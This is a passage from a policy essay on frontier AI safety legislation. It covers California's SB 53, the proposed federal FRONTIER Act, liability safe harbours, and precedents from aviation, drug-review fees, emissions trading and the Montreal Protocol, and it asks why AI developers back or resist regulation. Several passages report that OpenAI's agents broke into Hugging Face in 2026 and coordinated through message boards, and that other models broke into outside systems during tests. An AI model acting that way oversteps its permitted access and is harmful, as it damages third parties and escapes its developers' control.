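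The FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House in late November. Saxena reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing that month and a floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan was considering going ahead without him. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Protection from lawsuits

A liability safe harbour protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets a stated standard. It offers developers relief from a cost with no clear upper limit, but people injured by a model would lose some of their right to compensation.

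Protecting developers from lawsuits may also lead to more injuries. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and a $5 million precaution would reduce the chance to 1 in 10,000. If the developer has to pay for the damage, the precaution cuts its expected loss from $10 million to $1 million, so it is worth buying. A developer with complete immunity would save $5 million by skipping it. A safe harbour therefore makes sense only if it requires precautions at least as good as those developers would take for fear of lawsuits.

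Dean Ball, co-author of the Carnegie proposal, tried to design such conditions in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. Developers that chose to join would get protection from tort suits (claims for compensation for harm) when customers misused their models, but would lose it if they behaved recklessly or deceived the body that certified them.

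Private certifiers might compete for developers' fees by asking little of them. Ball would let the government revoke the licence of a certifier that ignores misconduct, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But a regulator might hesitate to strip several large companies of protection because of one company's misconduct.

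California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, started from a similar idea. The early drafts, from 2025, let the attorney general approve private certifiers and gave certified developers a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Trial lawyers and consumer groups had an obvious reason to object, since an injured person would have had to overcome a certificate the developer had paid for. Legislators amended the bill several times before Governor Newsom signed it in 2026. The early drafts show how a state might write this bargain, but they are not a guide to the defences available in California courts today.

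The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in the spring of 2026, SB 3444, would have required much less of developers in return. As WIRED reported in April, it would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer had to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so a negligent company that published the reports would have been protected. Anthropic opposed the bill.

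That would have been a poor trade for the public. Large developers already published most of these documents and now have to publish them under state law, so the bill would have added little safety. It would also have removed the threat of lawsuits over the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent. SB 315, the Illinois law that did pass, gives developers a much smaller concession by banning private suits over violations of the act itself.

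The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers, but developers could still be sued. If a model caused a catastrophe after a licensed verifier had assessed it, victims could sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations would risk a claim for billions of dollars in return for an assessment fee. But this protection is so broad that the main risk to a careless verifier would be losing its licence. Congress could instead cap a verifier's liability at several times its fee, so that a careless verifier could still lose money.

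### Shared computing

SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that researchers and start-ups could use. The law sets up a group to plan it and report to the legislature by January 2027. The cluster depends on money in a later state budget, so the legislature can abandon it without repealing anything.

CalCompute, a public computing cluster, offers frontier developers almost nothing because they already own or rent far larger clusters. It might even help their future rivals. The benefits go to universities and small companies, and the University of California registered its support for the bill.

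A publicly funded computing cluster is better understood as a way to recruit allies than as compensation for developers. The people incident disclosure might protect are hard to organise, but a university that expects free computing time has a reason to send someone to the hearing. Taxpayers fund the cluster, and the cost depends on its size. The risk is that the money never arrives, which would leave the university with no reason to defend the rest of the law when the industry asks for amendments.

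### Confidential reports and aviation

Keeping incident reports confidential is the easiest concession for a legislature to make, because the regulator still learns what happened. Developers avoid bad publicity and are less likely to reveal secrets to rivals. But researchers, journalists and customers can't judge an incident for themselves or notice when an official has ignored it. As a compromise, the regulator could publish each report after two or three years, when most of its commercial secrets are out of date.

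The FRONTIER Act would limit incident reports to officials who need to see them. But its explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests covers verifiers' assessments, not the incident reports. General exemptions for business secrets might protect those reports, but a company would have to rely on an official or judge to apply them. CCIA asked for an explicit exemption when the Commerce Department proposed compute reporting in 2024, and the companies would probably ask for one here.

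American aviation has used this kind of exchange for more than 50 years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

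NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who broke a rule unintentionally can also avoid a fine or suspension by filing a report within ten days, if the event was not an accident or crime and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The public gives up punishing some honest mistakes, though the FAA can still record the violations.

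The programme has received more than two million reports, and NASA has used them to warn airlines and airports about confusing charts, runway markings and equipment. This is good evidence that people will report problems when they trust the recipient and get something in return. It is weaker evidence that the reports prevent crashes, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is.

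Removing names hides which of hundreds of thousands of pilots made a mistake, but with only eight AI developers, a description of the model may be enough to identify the company. Pilots mostly fear the regulator, whereas developers probably fear lawsuits more, and the FAA's waiver does not stop an injured passenger from suing. Extending immunity to lawsuits would bring back the problems of a liability shield.

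The aviation model fits individual employees better. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public send confidential incident reports to the Commerce Department, and an engineer could presumably do the same. An agency like NASA, with technical knowledge and no power to fine anyone, could also collect reports of near misses that fall short of a critical safety incident. California and New York mostly require reports after harm has occurred, so they miss many events of the kind that people in aviation learn from most.

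### Faster decisions and drug-review fees

By the early 1990s, American drug companies typically waited about two years for a decision on a new drug because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had too few reviewers. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, the companies agreed to pay fees, and the FDA agreed to use the money to meet deadlines. The fee for a full application now exceeds $4 million, an amount a successful drug can earn in a day.

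The law also guarded against broken promises. The agency had to spend the fees on drug review, and it could collect them only if Congress kept up its own funding, so Congress could not use the fees to replace that funding. The programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it, which lets each side punish the other for breaking the deal. Congress has renewed it every time.

Review times for standard drugs fell to little more than a year by the end of the decade, and in 2002 the Government Accountability Office credited the fees with bringing drugs to patients sooner. Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved at least 140,000 years of life, more than their upper estimate of the years lost to unsafe drugs. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, though FDA staff disputed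 their data. Some of the speed may therefore have come from less careful reviews, and the FDA also depends on the industry for much of its budget.

The exchange worked because no company could sell a drug without the FDA's approval. Frontier developers need no approval to release a model in the United States, so a regulator can't offer them faster approval in return for fees. New York and Illinois charge fees without offering faster service, so the fees are an ordinary cost to developers.

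Permits for data centres might be a closer match, because developers do wait for official decisions on them. Congress could offer faster federal reviews to companies that accept audits and incident disclosure. Part of the burden would then fall on people living near the sites, and the November ballot measures showed how unpopular data centres already are. If Congress ever required approval before release, guaranteed deadlines funded by fees would be a serious option. The FDA's experience suggests, however, that a regulator should be free to miss a deadline when a case is hard.

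### Free permits for sulphur dioxide

Congress compensated polluters directly in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. It capped power plants' total emissions of sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, and required each plant to hold a permit, called an allowance, for every ton it emitted. The government gave away about 97% of the allowances, mostly in proportion to past fuel use, and auctioned or sold the rest. Plants could trade allowances, so a plant that cut its emissions cheaply could sell the ones it no longer needed.

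Free allowances also let Congress win support state by state without raising the long-term cap. Plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio, which burned a lot of high-sulphur coal, received an extra 200,000 allowances a year in the first phase. The public gave up the revenue that auctioning all the allowances could have raised.

Power plants' emissions fell from about 16 million tons in 1990 to about 10 million in 2005, even though they burned more coal. Trading cut the cost of the reductions, according to Schmalensee and Stavins (2013), although cheaper rail transport of low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana also helped. Companies that had saved their allowances saw the price rise above $1,000 a ton in 2005, then fall almost to zero by 2012 after court rulings and new regulations restricted trading between states. They had no claim to compensation for the loss because the 1990 law had said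 that an allowance was not a property right.

Allowances work for sulphur dioxide because one ton is much like another and chimney monitors can measure how much is emitted. Safety reports have no such unit, and letting one developer pay another to report its incidents would achieve nothing. Allowances would suit AI only if a government limited the total computing power used for frontier training. It could then give existing developers free permits to win their support. The permits would be valuable, and a new company would have to buy them from its established rivals before it could compete, much as Stigler expected of rules that an industry supports.

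## How AI developers differ from organised veto players

A legislature needs to offer developers a concession only if they could otherwise stop the bill. Some interest groups can regularly block what they oppose. Homeowners block apartment buildings, and dentists have kept other businesses from whitening teeth. Frontier developers have more money than either group, but three states have passed laws that bind them. Some developers have also asked for rules that Olson's theory predicts they would fight.

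### Six points of comparison

| | Homeowners opposing new housing | A dentists' association | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal veto | Sometimes close to one | Sometimes close to one | None |
| Votes | Many, in the place that decides | Few, but in every district | Few, in a handful of cities |
| Unity | High | High | Low |
| Public sympathy | Fairly high locally | High | Low |
| Control of information | Low | Moderate | High |
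| Ability to leave or withhold products | Almost none | Some | Some, at great cost |

Texas long gave homeowners something close to a legal veto over rezoning near them. If the owners of 20% of the land within 200 feet of a site protested, the city council needed a three-quarters vote to approve the change. The legislature weakened this rule for housing in 2025. In North Carolina, six of the eight members of the board that regulated dentists were dentists elected by other dentists. The board told businesses not run by dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not exempt from antitrust law.

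Frontier developers are not veto players in Tsebelis's sense, so they have to persuade someone who is. Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, reports that two technology trade groups, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, called on Governor Newsom to veto SB 53, but he signed it.

Homeowners also have enough votes to sway local elections. The political scientists Einstein, Glick and Palmer read the minutes of planning meetings in Massachusetts and found that about 15% of the residents who commented on new housing supported it, while more than 60% opposed it. A councillor who ignores this opposition may lose the next election. AI developers' employees, by contrast, are too few to have much effect on a statewide vote.

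Their customers are far more numerous, and technology companies can sometimes mobilise them. In July 2015 Uber added a feature to its app that showed New Yorkers how long they would wait for a car under the mayor's proposed cap on its growth. The city dropped the cap within days. An AI company could try something similar if a bill threatened a popular product, but few users would write to a governor about a 72-hour reporting deadline.

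Homeowners near a building site mostly fear the same things, such as traffic and lower house prices, but AI developers compete with one another, so a rule can help one at another's expense. In Illinois, for example, OpenAI supported a bill to shield developers from lawsuits and Anthropic opposed it.

The public has little sympathy for developers. In a September 2026 poll reported in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a Pew poll in which 57% rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25% rated its benefits as high. The companies' leaders have added to the worry. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, while a dentists' association would be unlikely to talk about its members' work in this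 way.

Developers have more control over information than most blocking groups do. A city can check homeowners' claims about traffic by counting cars, but a legislator usually has to ask a developer what its model did during training. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI employees revealed at a security conference that the models had worked together through message boards, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The victim of an attack may notice it without the developer's help, but only the developer has the full record of how it happened.

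Developers can also threaten to leave a state or keep products out of it. In its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) warned that the bill could drive engineers out of California. It quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Senator Wiener answered that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) also quotes his complaint that the letter "doesn’t criticise a single provision of the bill".

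Withholding a product is a more credible threat than moving an office. Doctors in Saskatchewan closed most of their practices for 23 days in July 1962 to protest against public medical insurance. The province kept the insurance but let doctors practise outside it. Meta similarly said in July 2024 that it would withhold its next multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) from the European Union, saying European regulators were too unpredictable.

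Carrying out a threat to leave California over a disclosure rule would cost a developer far more than it could save. A developer with $70 billion in revenue, 5% of it from California, would give up $3.5 billion a year by withdrawing. That is 350 times a deliberately high guess of $10 million for all its compliance costs. None of the large developers appears to have pulled its models from California since SB 53 took effect. They might withdraw over unlimited liability, which could cost them more than the California market is worth.

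Frontier developers therefore depend more than homeowners do on money, expertise and officials who already agree with them. These help considerably in a private meeting about a bill's wording, but much less when voters are paying attention or when a rival developer tells the same official that the bill is fine.

### Why two rivals may both want a rule

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to disclose their safety failures. If both disclose, each learns from the other's mistakes and customers trust the industry more. If only one does, it gets bad headlines and loses its customers to its silent rival. The numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to them.

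| | Rival discloses | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Company discloses** | 3 for each | 0 for the company, 4 for its rival |
| **Company withholds** | 4 for the company, 0 for its rival | 1 for each |

If its rival discloses, a company gets 4 by withholding and 3 by disclosing. If its rival withholds, the company gets 1 by withholding and 0 by disclosing. Withholding is better in both cases, so both companies withhold and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both disclosed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A binding rule would make both companies disclose, so each has reason to support it, even though each would break a voluntary promise to disclose.

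Anthropic (2025) made nearly the same argument when it endorsed SB 53, warning that without a law, competition could push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Senator Wiener's office likewise said the bill would turn voluntary commitments into "a level playing field".

The two companies might both disclose without a law if they play the game repeatedly. Suppose each discloses until the other stops, and then withholds for good. A company that stops first gains 1 immediately (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). It does better to keep disclosing if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. Companies that expect to compete for years would probably meet that condition.

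But this works only if each company can see what the other does. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, but outsiders can't easily check whether it has hidden an incident. A law therefore adds more by requiring incident disclosure than by requiring frameworks, which many developers were publishing anyway. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, according to Maginative's *Anthropic backs California’s New AI safety Bill, SB 53*.

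Voluntary publication has also come under the kind of pressure Anthropic described. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025, weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. The next month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In the game, silence earns a developer one extra point whatever its rival does, so the expected penalty must be worth more than one point to deter it. If a point is worth $10 million and the state has an even chance of discovering a hidden incident, the fine would have to exceed $20 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation and New York's is $3 million. These fines would be too small to deter a developer that gained $10 million from silence, though whistleblowers, lawsuits and the embarrassment of discovery might.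 The actual gain from silence is unknown and may be much smaller.

A developer's position also depends on whether the law covers its rivals. If a law binds only one of two rival companies, that company gets a payoff of 0, which is worse than having no law. A developer that supports disclosure therefore has good reason to want a national or international rule. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asks for mandatory American rules and compatible standards abroad.

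Finally, the burden of complying with the rule has to be fairly small. Both companies gain 2 points from moving to mutual disclosure, so they would oppose a rule if complying took 3 points from each. A company can therefore support incident reports and fight a licensing system without contradicting itself.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can also gain from a rule because it hurts a competitor more. Suppose a new law requires developers to monitor their models throughout training. One developer already does this and would spend an extra $5 million a year on paperwork. Its rival would spend $50 million and release its next model a month late. If the delay moves $200 million of sales to the first developer, and a tenth of that is profit, the first developer gains $20 million, or $15 million after paying for the paperwork.

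A growing number of companies lobby for climate rules that make their own production more expensive. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, explains this using what economists call raising rivals' costs. The rules cost some companies more than others, and market share moves towards those that expect to adjust cheaply. Lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill fits this account, since companies that expected to gain from the bill outspent those that expected to lose.

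Anthropic looks like such a company. It said SB 53 would formalise practices it already followed, and it told KQED that if it could meet such standards while growing fast and making a profit, other large companies could too. But it also said in its endorsement that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar practices. If most of its main rivals already complied, requiring them to comply could not have hurt them much. Raising rivals' costs is therefore a weak explanation for Anthropic's support, unless it was thinking mainly of the few rivals that did not yet comply or of those that might drop their commitments later.

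The explanation fits a later request from OpenAI better. In August 2026 the company asked California to require developers to monitor models during development and to strengthen their cybersecurity. OpenAI had just built such safeguards, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Any competitor without them would have had to build them too.

### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

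DuPont, then the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is the best-known example of a company supporting limits on its own product. CFCs cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974, two chemists warned that they could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger, but for years it disputed the evidence and opposed further regulation.

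British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont supported international limits on CFCs the next year. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC production. But in early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic reductions. About three weeks later, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. A case study by the business school INSEAD (2026) calls this the end of nearly two decades of "tergiversation" (equivocation).

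*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's economic interests helped shape the treaty, along with the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and the alternatives promised better margins. But customers had little reason to pay more for a substitute while cheap CFCs were available, and a producer that switched alone would have lost business to foreign competitors. An international limit solved both problems. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* adds that limits on supply would raise the price of the remaining CFCs, so DuPont could profit from the old product as well as its replacement. Twenty years later, the company supported a phase-out of hydrofluorocarbons, one group of replacements.

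DuPont changed its position when some kind of regulation already looked likely, and it preferred one international rule to a stricter American one that would have left foreign producers alone. OpenAI faced a similar choice in 2026, with state laws multiplying and Congress interested. But CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas frontier models are most of what OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and a disclosure law doesn't create a profitable substitute for those models. DuPont's history therefore makes it plausible that developers will support rules on how they build and test models, but it gives little reason to expect support for limits on building them.

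### A divided record

| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, then welcomed it | Signed |
| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Signed, with reservations |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it "a positive step" once it was law | Refused |
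| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, supported it | Took no prominent position | Signed one chapter of three |

Anthropic is the most consistent supporter, but Amodei told KQED that it had worried SB 1047's precise tests would be too rigid for a fast-moving field. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic also called for more than the bill required, including greater detail about developers' tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. These requests would add to Anthropic's own work, so self-interest alone is a less complete explanation of its position.

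The EU code of practice lets developers voluntarily show that they comply with the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act. Refusing did not exempt Meta from the act, so it has to prove its compliance in some other way.

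Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is the one closest to California's and New York's laws. It said the rest of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. A developer can evidently tolerate safety duties and still oppose copyright rules, since the claims of publishers and artists could cost it much more.

### OpenAI before and after Hugging Face

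OpenAI changed its position more than any other developer. A year after opposing SB 1047, it lobbied against SB 53 and warned Governor Newsom about the burden on small companies. "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot," it wrote, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a path towards "harmonization with the federal government".

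OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on 3 June, proposed a federal system modelled on the state laws, with independent audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. In exchange, the company wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier safety, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. On 15 July, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, praised the laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a national standard.

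Five days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, according to its account. Its requests then became more specific. On 21 August, exactly two years after its letter against SB 1047, OpenAI asked California to add monitoring and security duties to SB 53. On 9 September, it called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support. Six days later, it backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, its first support for a federal requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

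OpenAI had supported the Illinois audits and published its blueprint before the incident, so the incident cannot have started this change, but it probably affected what OpenAI asked for. The company now wants developers to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security their models break through during development or testing. This would close a gap that OpenAI's own agents exposed in California's law, which would not require a report of most such break-ins unless someone died or was injured.

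OpenAI also seems to have reduced its demands. In June it wanted preemption in return for federal rules. In his September statement, Lehane did not list preemption among his requests, and he urged states to keep passing laws until Congress acted. He still hoped Congress would eventually turn the states' common rules into a national standard.

OpenAI may have given up little by making these endorsements. All four California bills had already passed the legislature, so supporting them carried little risk. Lehane also listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI had supported, without mentioning the company's earlier lobbying. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, remained a major personal donor to Leading the Future. Charlie Blaettler, who works for a group opposed to that network, told Reuters that some industry leaders "want to pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is".

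The reason for the support affects how long it will last. If OpenAI changed its position because of public anger, it may change back when the anger fades. If it changed because it has already paid for monitoring and wants rivals to do the same, its interest will last as long as its rivals lag behind. In *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, Shah connects the September request to the agents that went rogue, while OpenAI says it reconsidered because of the recent jump in its models' abilities. All of these may have contributed.

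The break-in also gave supporters of incident disclosure a real case of a model harming another company to cite instead of a hypothetical catastrophe. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help Congress quickly assess the causes of AI failures, according to Lau and colleagues. One of its leaders is Nathaniel Moran, a Republican whom Leading the Future had supported. That same month, a group of business leaders called for mandatory incident reporting and government power to stop catastrophically risky releases. Neither step depended on the Hugging Face incident alone, since other developers' models had also broken into outside systems during tests.

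### Dissent inside the companies

Developers are also divided internally. In August 2024 two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, publicly criticised the company's opposition to SB 1047. The next month more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. The signatories were a tiny share of those companies' staff, and Newsom vetoed the bill.

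Staff have more influence over their employers than over governors. Skilled researchers are scarce, and *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists talent among the limited resources that make it hard to enter the market. An unhappy researcher can move to a rival, taking years of experience with them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company chose not to renew it. OpenAI staff had some similar success in 2026, when they objected to the Brockmans' political donations.

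Employees can also weaken a developer's control of information. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger, so a company that hides an incident has to trust everyone who knows about it not to report it. This distinguishes developers from a homeowners' group, though many employees own shares and so have a financial reason to keep quiet.

### Whether associations and investors supply the unity

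A critic could reply that the split between developers is mostly for show, because other organisations block rules for them. Meta and OpenAI made polite statements when Newsom signed SB 53, but trade groups whose members included some of the large developers had asked him to veto it. A company can keep a good reputation this way while paying dues to an association that fights the bill.

An association can still speak for "the industry" when Anthropic dissents. It may also recruit companies outside AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto the day after OpenAI sent its letter, and made a similar argument that the bill would duplicate federal work. The two organisations could have agreed without secret coordination, since both preferred federal rules.

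Investors can provide another kind of unity. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many AI companies, including OpenAI, so it cares less about which of them wins than about how much regulation they all face. It also gave Leading the Future far more than a disclosure law would plausibly cost the companies it has invested in. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, said SB 53 risked "squeezing out startups" because it regulated how companies develop AI. He also welcomed talks in Congress about a federal standard.

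Rivalry between developers also may not last. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most advanced models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several can, because training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. If only two companies remained, they could easily agree on a lobbying position.

This objection holds for strict bills. OpenAI, Meta and Google all opposed SB 1047, and the associations, the investors and several members of Congress sided with them. The objection is weaker for disclosure rules. Associations asked for vetoes of SB 53 and Connecticut's AI law and got neither, and their objections did not stop the Illinois law. An association that calls a bill unworkable is easier to dismiss when two of the companies the bill would bind have told the same committee that they support it. The associations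 are more likely to win changes to the wording than to block the bill.

### Whether support is capture

The R Street Institute argues that legislators should instead be suspicious when developers support a rule, based on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the ban because it removed their legal competitors. Politicians could serve both while talking only about morality. In AI, safety advocates would be the Baptists and established developers the bootleggers.

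The theory allows that a developer may sincerely fear catastrophe and still shape a rule that hurts its competitors. The R Street Institute argues that developers have a strong motive to do this, because competition has cut the quality-adjusted price of AI models by about 80% since 2023, and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead with about ten more close behind. Established companies also know more about the technology than legislators do and already have lobbyists. Entrepreneurs who have not yet founded a company cannot object to a rule that will keep them out of the market.

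Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, provides some evidence for this argument. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside suppliers they used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of suppliers fell by 15% for European visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. The overall effects had faded by the end of 2018, but those in advertising lasted.

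Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel found larger effects on smartphone apps. They studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019 and estimated that the regulation caused about a third of available apps to leave the market. The number of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have handled personal data poorly, but such a large drop in new apps suggests that users lost good products too.

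SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act put their heavier duties only on large AI developers, whereas the data-protection regulation covers nearly every business that handles Europeans' personal data, with only minor exemptions for small ones. Lehane says that federal rules should cover a "handful" of well-resourced laboratories, leave start-ups alone and avoid "entrenching incumbents". A small company that starts a training run above 10^26 operations has to spend tens of millions of dollars on computing, so the cost of a transparency report is unlikely to deter it.

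Established companies' trade associations asked for a veto of SB 53, which also fits poorly with capture, because they should have welcomed a bill that favoured their members. They also complained that the bill went too easy on small developers, which is closer to how Yandle's bootleggers would behave.

The objection still partly holds, because a start-up that grows will eventually face all the duties. The monitoring that OpenAI wants would cost far more than a report. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that expanded rules could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers, though he thought the safeguards might also be necessary. How much the rules would protect established developers depends on the type of cost. A monitoring team costs about the same for a large developer as for a small one, which favours the large one. The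 computing power needed to check a model's behaviour probably grows with the amount of training, so a smaller developer would pay less.

The R Street Institute prefers private governance, in which insurers, standards bodies and competing certifiers set the rules. These groups could move faster than a legislature, but they too would depend on what developers told them. Insurers will also have almost no record of past losses until someone collects incident reports.

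A licensing system would be a much clearer sign of capture than disclosure is. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models. A newcomer would then need an official's permission to compete, and established companies could influence how hard that permission was to get. None of the three state laws includes a licence. If developers start to press for one, or for lower revenue thresholds that would cover younger competitors, legislators will have good reason to treat their support as a sign of capture.
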